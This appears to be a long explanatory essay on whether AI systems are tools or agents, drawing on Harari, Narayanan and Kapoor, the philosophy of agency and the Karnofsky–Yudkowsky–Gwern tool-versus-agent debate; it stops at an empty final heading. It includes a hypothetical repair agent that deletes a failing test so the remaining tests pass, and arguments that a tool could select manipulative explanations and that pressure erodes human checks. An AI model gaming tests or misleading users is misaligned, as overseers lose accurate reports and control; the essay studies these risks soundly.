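# Is AI more than a tool? The arguments about machine agency and about calling AI a technological revolution

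## Two questions in one dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as writing, planning or diagnosing a disease. Most of the current argument about AI concerns language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on a language model, as do the newer products that their makers sell as "AI agents", which write software, search files and fill in forms for a person.

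People disagree sharply about how much AI systems matter, and the disagreement often looks like a dispute over whether to call them tools. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent and not just another tool, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. Nine months earlier, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool, and that people should understand it the way they understand electricity or the internet.

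The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether AI is a tool or an agent. A tool has effects only through the decisions of the person using it, while an agent pursues goals by choosing its own actions. People also disagree about what else an agent must have, such as beliefs or goals of its own. The second question is how much AI will change the economy, politics and daily life, and how soon.

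Whether AI is an agent and how large its effects will be are separate questions, but many people treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. They take "just a tool" to mean that the effects will be small, and "agent" to mean that they will be enormous. A few cases show why neither inference holds.

### Kind does not settle size

Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a program to warn physicians when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program made little difference. It scored well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of its inputs, which recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. The test scores therefore depended partly on the diagnosis the program was supposed to supply. The program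 could affect patients only through physicians, who read its alerts and then acted on them or ignored them.

Electricity is a tool in the same sense, since a dynamo has no goals. Electrification still transformed factories and much of the economy around them, but slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, electric power barely affected the productivity statistics. The gains came once owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor place AI in the same category as electricity. Their term "normal" covers both, so it does not mean minor, though readers sometimes take it that way.

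A system can choose its own steps and still change very little. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes what happens when someone asks Claude, the company's AI model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, Claude may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. Nobody scripted that sequence, so Claude is acting as an agent by a modest definition, though the result is only one expense report.

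The remaining combination is an agent that changes who holds power, and no finished example of it exists yet. The journalist Derek Thompson describes the usual version in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). AI systems start doing the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the first country to get there gains a lasting lead in wealth and global power. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has put the chance of reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent. That is a forecast, so it deserves a different sort of scrutiny from the sepsis program or the expense report, which people can inspect.

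The two questions are still related. A system that has to wait for a person at every step can work only as fast as the person, so agency may well be one route to large effects, but it isn't the only one. A contributor to the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks whether chief executives might hand over much of their decision-making, including high-level strategy, to narrow but clever "Tool AI". An executive who approves whatever the software recommends still formally makes every decision, but power has shifted even though the software need not be an agent. The case also makes the definition of a tool somewhat harder to apply, because "through the decisions of the person using it" requires that the person is still deciding something.

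### Why "tech revolution" draws fire from both sides

The same confusion explains why some critics find the phrase "tech revolution" too grand for AI and others find it too small.

Critics who find the term "technological revolution" too grand for AI argue either that AI belongs to a revolution already under way or that it will spread through society at an ordinary pace. The economist Carlota Perez, for example, places it inside the information-technology revolution that began in the 1970s. Critics often cite radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 percent more radiologists since Hinton spoke, according to an article in Prospect. One hospital is not enough evidence for a claim about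 the whole economy, but it does show that a capable technology can be heavily used without having the effect that a famous expert thought obvious.

Other critics object that the phrase "technological revolution" is too small for AI. Steam, electricity and computers gave people new means of doing things but added no new actors to the world. If AI does add new actors, then calling it a revolution of any size puts it in the wrong category.

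The first complaint is about the size and pace of the change, and the second is about what kind of technology AI is. Both could be right, since AI might be the first technology that acts for itself and still need decades to reorganise an economy. Both could also be wrong, if AI turned out to be an ordinary tool that spread extremely fast.

"Normal" has been as contentious as "revolution". The *Prospect* article is deeply sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but uneasy about the word "normal". Thompson's reading of the word shows why people living through a "normal" technological change could find the label no comfort. Historically, it is normal for a new technology to inflate a financial bubble, create a monopoly on the scale of Standard Oil, put people out of work in the short run and go through years of dangerous use before regulators catch up.

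### How a language model becomes an AI agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email. An AI agent is a product that puts the model in a loop with other software, so that some of the model's text triggers actions.

Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, explains the mechanism in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), using the company's programming agent, Codex. A conventional program first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will receive. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available software tools, the location of the working folder, and the user's request. The program sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the program runs the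 command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

One instruction from a user can set off hundreds of these rounds. Codex resends the accumulated record each time because that is how the model gets information about what has happened so far. Every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once, so when the record grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

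Engineers call the software around the model the harness. A United Nations University report, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), uses the term for everything through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. Anthropic uses it more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the surrounding computer environment separately. For a newcomer, this difference matters much less than the fact that the model proposes actions and ordinary software carries them out.

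Whether "AI" is an agent may have a different answer for the model than for the product built around it. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or edit files inside a harness.

Whether an AI product is a tool may even depend on its settings. Anthropic lets users mark each type of action as always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked. If every action requires approval, nothing happens without a person's decision, so the product meets the definition of a tool. It stops meeting that definition if the user changes every setting to "always allow", although the model is the same. Anthropic also reports that users sometimes become inattentive when they face repeated approval requests. The product is then a tool according to its settings but not in practice, much like the adviser to the compliant chief executive.

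### What AI is, what it will become, how to treat it

Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis that "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. Most participants in the dispute make all three sorts of claim without separating them. Even Narayanan and Kapoor combine them in one phrase when they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", where "tool" is the description, "can" the prediction and "should" the prescription.

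The two questions can be answered separately. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a detailed story of a near future in which AI transforms the world within a few years. In 2025 the three wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the normal technology view, and others. In it, the two camps agree that AI will mostly function as a tool until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. They also agree on much of what should be done, including a rule that current AI systems should have no autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Their disagreement is almost entirely about predictions, namely whether strong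 AGI is likely within about a decade and whether obstacles outside the laboratory will hold it back.

Descriptions, predictions and prescriptions need different evidence. A person can check a description by examining existing systems, but must date the result. A prediction needs trends and an account of what might interrupt them. A prescription depends on values as well as facts, and can be sound even if the matching description is false. For example, a legislature could treat AI agents as tools, and hold whoever runs one liable for everything it does, without deciding what they are.

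Prescriptions can also affect predictions, because whether AI stays a tool depends partly on what companies choose to build and what governments let them deploy. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this point when they reject the idea that technology determines its own future. But it also means that a forecast of continued human control over AI partly assumes that people will do what is needed to maintain it.

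### What AI agents can do in late 2026

When the two camps wrote their joint essay in 2025, they expected that AI short of strong AGI would be unable to work on its own for long periods. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives figures on its research staff's use of agents. On tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents working alone succeeded 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

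Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the improvement since March may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, as OpenAI concedes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction. OpenAI describes people as still central to the research.

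Outside measurements also suggest that AI is improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT managed programming tasks of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours. The margin of error for that estimate ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model was already solving some of the hardest problems METR had. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still found that abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

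AI models still lag in judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test closer to an ordinary job, in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

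## What would make a machine an agent

Harari uses a knife to explain the difference between a tool and an agent. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to kill someone. According to the transcript Digital Watch published, he told his audience at Davos that AI is a knife that makes this choice for itself. He had drawn the same contrast in an earlier interview with Nathan Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. He said that the people who invent a printing press decide what to print, and the people who invent an atom bomb decide which cities to bomb, but an AI system could start making both decisions.

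However, "decide" can mean several things. A chess program decides on a move in the sense that it picks one out of many, while a judge's decision involves having reasons and answering for them. Harari also says that the knife could commit murder. Murder requires intent, which is why a falling rock can kill people but can't murder them. Philosophers have proposed standards of agency to match these different senses, and a machine can meet some and fail others.

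To compare them, suppose a shop's invoicing program gets some totals wrong, and the owner tells an AI agent to repair it. The agent runs the program's tests, which check its output against known correct answers. One test fails, so the agent opens the relevant file, writes that the program seems to subtract the discount twice, and deletes a line. Then a different test fails, so the agent restores the line and makes a smaller change elsewhere. When every test passes, it writes a summary and stops. The shop also has a thermostat and employs a human programmer.

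### Predicting a machine by its goals

The least demanding standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. People can work from its physics, as they do with a falling stone, or from its design, as they do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time whatever is inside it. They can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it believes and wants, and expecting it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. He held that any system whose behaviour people can predict well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is no further fact about belief to discover.

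The view is attractive because people already judge one another this way. The shop owner knows what her programmer wants by observing what he says and does, without inspecting his brain.

The standard objection is that thermostats seem to pass this test too. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes that Dennett himself sometimes extended the intentional stance to them. One can say that a thermostat wants the room at 65 degrees, perceives that it is colder, and thinks that closing a switch will help, and this predicts what it does every time. If that is enough to give a thermostat beliefs, then saying that an AI system has beliefs tells us little about it.

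In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition" that excludes thermostats as agents. A hungry animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers just that range of behaviour. Saying that the animal wants food does cover it, and so allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. In a thermostat, one mechanism already explains everything that wanting would explain, so saying that the thermostat wants something adds nothing.

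The repair agent passes even with Bennett's condition added. Someone who knows only that it is trying to get the tests to pass can predict that it will look at the failing test and undo a change that breaks something else. The loop in the harness is a single simple mechanism, but it explains only why the model keeps getting called, not which line of the file gets edited. The human programmer passes more fully, because his beliefs and wants also predict when he goes to lunch and whether he'll ask for a raise. Since this is a matter of degree, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, rather than whether it "is" one.

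Whether a model acts as though it has beliefs can be measured. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 different questions about every case. Some asked how likely something was, but most asked for a decision, such as whether to order the kidney test if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a false alarm. If a model acts as though it has a belief about the patient, all 16 answers should be consistent with a single probability. Smolin and Wilder inferred this probability from some of the answers and used it to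 predict the rest.

The predictions worked well for the most capable models, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They stayed accurate for kinds of request and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their statistics. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Wording also affected these models more. They often needed more confidence to act when the request described a bet than when it described the same stakes as the consequences of a mistake.

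This is good evidence that Dennett's strategy works on strong models. But it covers one-off judgments, whereas repairing a program takes many steps. It also concerns beliefs and does little to show whether the models have goals of their own, because the requests supplied the payoffs. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that language models believe anything.

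### Responding, continuing and adapting

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wanted a standard that doesn't mention minds. They require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to its surroundings. An autonomous one can also change its state without an outside stimulus. An adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. Floridi and Sanders add that a system meets or fails these conditions only at a "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to look at.

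Engineers use a similar definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt their actions in response. Both definitions have practical appeal because anyone can check whether a machine meets them without first solving the problem of other minds, and because they identify machines that can do harm while nobody is giving them orders.

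An ordinary thermostat is interactive but fails the rest of the test, because it waits for the temperature to change and always follows the same rule. The human programmer passes. Whether the repair agent passes depends on the observer. The shop owner sees a system that keeps working for half an hour after one instruction and tries a new approach when the old one fails. An engineer who looks only at the language model sees a fixed set of numbers that produces text only when the harness sends it a prompt. By Floridi and Sanders's standard, the system is an agent as the owner sees it but not as the engineer does, and both views are correct.

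The obvious objection to this standard is that it can't settle an argument between two observers if its answer changes with the observer. Floridi and Sanders used their levels to argue that computers are or may soon be moral agents, but *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

A defender can reply that the right level depends on why someone is asking. An owner deciding whether to leave the agent running overnight needs to know how it behaves from the outside. If she wants to know why it keeps making the same mistake, she may need the engineer's view. This reply is reasonable, and it can also be used against people who dismiss AI agents as "just numbers", because a neuroscientist could describe the human programmer at a level where his autonomy disappears too. The drawback is that the standard now concerns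 what somebody needs to know about a machine more than what the machine is, which makes it closer to Dennett's view than its vocabulary suggests.

### Beliefs and desires on the inside

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider more demanding theories, including some that require a believer to have the right sort of internal states. They argue that some existing AI systems already qualify. Their main example is a group of characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character ran on a language model, GPT-3.5, and a file in which the software stored observations, goals and plans as English sentences. One character's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character then met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into the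 plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test this design against several theories of the mind, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are representations inside the head. On Fodor's view, a belief must be able to be true or false, and a desire must be able to be satisfied or not. Both must also cause behaviour, and common-sense psychology must be roughly right about how they do so. The sentences in a character's file seem to meet all these conditions. Fodor also held that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the inner language of these agents is English.

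This standard can separate machines that behave alike, which is a reason to prefer it to Dennett's. A machine that looked up each response in an enormous table might be just as predictable as one that stored information and planned with it. The repair agent meets this standard reasonably well. Its record contains the sentence about subtracting the discount twice, which is either true or false and leads the agent to delete a line. The owner's request acts as a desire. A thermostat has a metal strip that bends with the temperature, but nothing that combines with a goal to produce a plan.

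Some philosophers would still deny that a language model with a text file has beliefs. One school defines beliefs by their role in human psychology, and such a system is organised very differently from a human being. The usual reply is that this definition rules out unfamiliar minds from the start. Others, including Eric Schwitzgebel, count conscious experience as part of belief, so a machine without it could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if an advanced alien species made contact, people could plausibly know that it had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether it was conscious.

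A more practical worry is that a sentence stored in a file called "beliefs" may not function as a belief. That depends on whether the sentence governs what the system does. Two experiments from 2026 bear on this, and they support somewhat different conclusions.

Steinmetz Yalon, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for beliefs in a model's internal activity. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that came with a false claim. One such claim, attributed to *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, was that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, which was made by Nissan. While the model reasoned, they copied its internal activity into a separate run, in which the model was asked to describe what that activity stood for. They counted how often the description mentioned Nissan and how often Fiat, and treated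 the difference as a measure of which belief was stronger, with positive scores favouring the true answer. On factual questions without a false claim, Gemma's median score was 0.45, and simply asserting the false answer lowered it to −0.35. Llama's fell from 0.61 to 0.21. False claims from an encyclopaedia had more influence than similar claims from an anonymous Reddit post.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then boosted the internal activity for whichever answer the model had not chosen. The model's preference moved towards the boosted answer in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. So the activity does influence the answer. The effect is weaker than it may sound, because any movement towards the boosted answer counted as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same.

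Another test examined whether models can monitor their own beliefs. After 30 labelled examples, a model had to classify the measured strength of one of its beliefs as low, medium or high. The models were right between 34 and 54 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing, which suggests anything from no self-knowledge to a modest amount.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an agent, a small model (gpt-oss-20b) that had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a maze written out as text. It made 3,194 moves in 200 attempts. The researchers also asked the model about its situation in separate queries, and they describe three cases in which it correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into the wall anyway. On a subset of decisions, they tracked the model's preferred move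 while it reasoned and recorded 682 changes of preference. In only 14 of these did any of its reports about the current situation go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the changes rarely came from correcting a belief.

Written text had a much stronger effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying its second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move every time when it had been less than 70 percent sure of its first choice. Even when it had been at least 95 percent sure, it switched 62.5 percent of the time. Pushing its internal activity towards a target move produced that move in only 3.6 percent of cases, no better than a random push. This doesn't directly contradict Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who used other models and tasks and counted much smaller shifts as successes.

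The maze experiment gives Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini some support, because sentences do drive what the agent does, as their argument requires. But the model can have accurate information about a wall and fail to act on it, so "it believes there is a wall" predicts its behavior less well than it would a person's. The problem may be smaller in better models, since Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rises with capability, and Okcu and colleagues tested only one model in one maze. A shop owner whose repair agent edits the wrong line would need to know whether it misread the file, since better information would fix only that problem.

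### Owning what one does

If a stranger can change an agent's preferred action by inserting a sentence into its reasoning, the preference may not have been the agent's own. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sets the strictest standard in this dispute. By that standard, no current language model is the kind of agent that can bear moral responsibility.

Keshet distinguishes being mistaken, as when someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, from malfunctioning, as when a thermometer shows 22 degrees in a freezing room. The thought is about the yard for the person who has it, whereas the reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet calls the first kind of aboutness intrinsic intentionality and holds that a responsible agent must have it. The agent must also be able to treat its actions as its own, so that it can endorse them,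 take them back or answer for them.

Language models meet neither condition, in Keshet's view. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software typically picks one partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but this variation is no more a choice than the roll of a die. A model may also state in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without regarding either statement as binding.

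The best reason to accept such a demanding standard is that it fits how people assign blame. They blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who knocks over a lamp during an epileptic seizure. The person's body caused the damage, but the seizure involved no commitment that the person could defend or disown. By this standard, the repair agent is no more an agent than the thermostat, at any level of description. A human programmer who deletes the wrong line has made a mistake and can own up to it, whereas the repair agent has malfunctioned if it does the same.

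Critics can object that Keshet's argument from the machinery would also show that humans have no commitments, since a description of the programmer as a network of neurons doesn't contain any either. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised, and so needs to explain why neurons can support it and a language model's calculations can't. One reason Keshet gives is that models learn from text alone, so their symbols connect only to other symbols. This is weaker against an AI agent than against a chatbot, because the agent's edits make real tests pass or fail, and developers can use those results to train it further. Keshet answers that selecting whatever scores well by an external measure is different from recognising a reason as a reason. That may be right, but Keshet doesn't say what a machine would have to do to show that it recognised a reason, and would call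 even a fluent defence of its edit a simulation of reasoning.

One of Smolin and Wilder's results gives Keshet some support. They had two models start several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability more than once from each line. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to start. Two runs of one model can therefore produce different views about the same patient, and nothing marks either as the model's settled view. People's opinions also depend on their train of thought, but a person can later notice the conflict and resolve it.

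Other critics go further than Keshet and call it a category error to look for agents in language models at all.

### Prediction, blame and moral standing

Dennett's standard is enough for prediction. Suppose the repair agent can't find the fault in the discount and deletes the failing test instead, so that the remaining tests all pass. This will surprise an owner who thought the agent was pursuing correct invoices, but not one who thought it was pursuing passing tests. The owner needs the right account of the agent's goals, and a theory of consciousness wouldn't help her find it. Many of Harari's warnings are predictions of this sort, about AI systems that decide who gets a loan or which city to bomb. These warnings don't depend on AI having beliefs in any richer sense, and they become more pressing as companies find commercial reasons to give AI systems more freedom to act.

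Keshet's standard matters when assigning blame. If the human programmer had deleted the test, the owner could ask him why and warn or fire him if the answer was bad. She can also ask the AI agent why, and it will produce a reply, but all she can usefully do then is change its instructions, restrict its access or stop using it. Keshet leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. Floridi and Sanders take a middle position. They distinguish being the source of a harm, which can justify switching a machine off, from being responsible for it.

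*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* raises the harder question of whether a machine that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. If Keshet is right about machines, there might be nobody else to hold responsible, which is a good reason for the law to ensure that someone is. Harari asked the leaders at Davos whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property and bring lawsuits. Companies already have that status without being conscious, so a legislature could answer him without adopting any of these standards.

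Moral standing is about whether a being's interests count for its own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's standard bears on this because, on one leading theory, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied. If AI agents have desires, then things can go well or badly for them, perhaps even without consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that the uncertainty is large enough to make people reconsider how they treat AI systems. One possible objection draws on the philosopher Chris Heathwood's view that only desires that involve genuine attraction contribute to wellbeing, so a mere tendency to pursue something isn't enough.

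Harari calls AI an agent but doesn't think it has feelings. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* reports that, in an interview with *The Economist*, he defined consciousness as the capacity to suffer and said that present AI systems lack it. On that view, the repair agent doesn't suffer when a test fails, however persistently it works to make the test pass. A newborn baby, by contrast, has no plans and can't be blamed for anything, but its pain matters a great deal.

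## Why tools are turned into agents

Fifteen years ago, it was far from obvious that anyone would need an AI system that acts on its own. A charity evaluator and a handful of AI theorists argued about this at the time, and most of the reasons people give on either side still come from that argument.

### Reporting an action or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came to the subject while assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. The institute took it for granted that such an AI would have goals and act on them. Karnofsky thought it had skipped a step. In a 2012 critique, part of which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he described two programs that start with the same calculation:

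- A tool works out which action A would maximise a quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. It then reports A to the user, with the likely consequences and some other actions that score well.
- An agent works out which action A would maximise P, given D. It then carries out A.

If programmers can separate the calculation from what is done with its result, they can choose whether the program displays the result or acts on it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to try to trick the driver, since it isn't trying to maximise anything by getting its advice accepted.

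He argued that this should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, because practically all software could already run this way. He also thought a tool would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful, partly because people could inspect its reasoning before doing anything.

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, had already pointed out how little separates the two designs. In emails that followed a call, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discussed what would happen if someone connected a trivial "master" program to a powerful tool. The program would repeatedly ask the tool for the best next step towards some goal and carry out each answer. Much the same loop now turns a language model into an AI agent. Karnofsky agreed that a tool this powerful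 would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world. He also thought that hooking Google Maps up to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but companies have since built driverless taxis.

Karnofsky's critique also contains an early sketch of how a tool might gradually become an agent. Critics had told him that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that the tool could recommend what data to collect, and that people could drop particular steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. This is a sensible way to build trust in a machine, but someone who follows it for long enough ends up with an agent without ever deciding to build one, much as a user does by switching one permission after another to "always allow".

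### What a tool would have to explain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in 2012. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from 2023, summarizes his argument as being that tool AI is hard to build and isn't obviously how people will or should build AGI.

Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty lies in the instruction to report the plan to the user, which sounds harmless. A chess computer can tell a player to move a pawn, but if the player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more capable tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm unaided that the protein would fold as predicted. The user can take such plans on trust. Alternatively, the programmers can require plans that people understand, but then they have to specify what a good explanation is.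 If the program scores explanations by how well things turn out, it may select a false one that gets people to do the right thing. If it scores them by how accurate the user's expectations become, it may select a gloomy forecast that comes true because the user believed it.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* develops the same worry. The best plan for an ambitious goal would probably read like a long series of emails, payments and computer commands, so people would judge the tool's summary rather than the plan itself. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". One reader objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, whereas Karnofsky imagined a transparent one.

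The reader was right about Karnofsky's view in 2012, but Karnofsky later gave it up. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes a broad change in his views on the risks of AI, and Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the technical reasons. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, makes it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

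Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually makes suggestions. Computers move data around in memory and cars change the fuel mix without human approval. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without it. People notice the software that does need their approval because they have to respond to it. Programmers include a step for human advice where it is worth the delay, and Yudkowsky thought it usually isn't.

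### The price of waiting for a person

The essayist Gwern Branwen turned that remark into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" in the title is figurative, since people are the ones who want the tools to be agents.

Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a decision takes, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If a human overseer takes up half the time in a trading process, for example, a faster program can at most double the overall speed.

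The pressure to drop human checks grows as the machine improves. Suppose an AI system drafts a report in 50 minutes and a person checks it in 10. Dropping the check saves a sixth of the time. If a better system drafts the report in 5 minutes and the check still takes 10, dropping the check saves two thirds.

The person may also stop improving the result. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs did most of the playing, and people who weren't grandmasters won games by choosing well among the suggested moves. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, sometimes errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the openings.

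Chess is a favourable example for the argument, because the programs became better than every human player and losing a game does little harm. Most work isn't like that yet. OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks, so it is worth a researcher's time to check their work. Speed can also make failures worse. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system went wrong. A firm in that business can't stay profitable with many people overseeing each decision, so when something breaks, its staff may struggle to find the fault before the losses mount. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents or even stop it in places, but "the pressure will always be there". People want directions, he says, because they want to get somewhere.

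### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system that chooses its own data, computation and experiments learns more from each of them.

Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she tests at random temperatures, she will need about a thousand tests. If she tests at the midpoint of the range, and then keeps testing at the midpoint of whichever half contains the answer, she will need about ten, since ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. On simple problems of this kind, using earlier results to choose each test reduces the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

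AI systems can make similar choices at several levels. While working on an answer, a model can focus on some parts of the input and decide how long to continue. During training, it can select the examples that will teach it most. It can also experiment. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which took it to professional level. It then played against itself, explored positions that never appeared in those games, and became better than any human player.

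Gwern also argues that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Gwern's argument is weakest in its broad use of "action". A model that gives more weight to one part of a sentence than another is making a choice only in a very limited sense, and its effects on the world may still depend entirely on its user. AlphaGo learned by playing, but in its famous matches a person placed the stones on the board. So Gwern gives a strong reason to let AI systems make choices while they learn, and a weaker one to let them act unsupervised afterwards. The two reasons are equally strong where learning requires experiments in the real world, as it does in much of science.

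He would reply that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings. Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool is Google Maps, but so many drivers follow it and similar services that the recommended routes change the traffic they are supposed to describe, sometimes for the worse. That is a good reason to study the effects of tools, but a program can cause a traffic jam without aiming to.

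### The intelligence forklift

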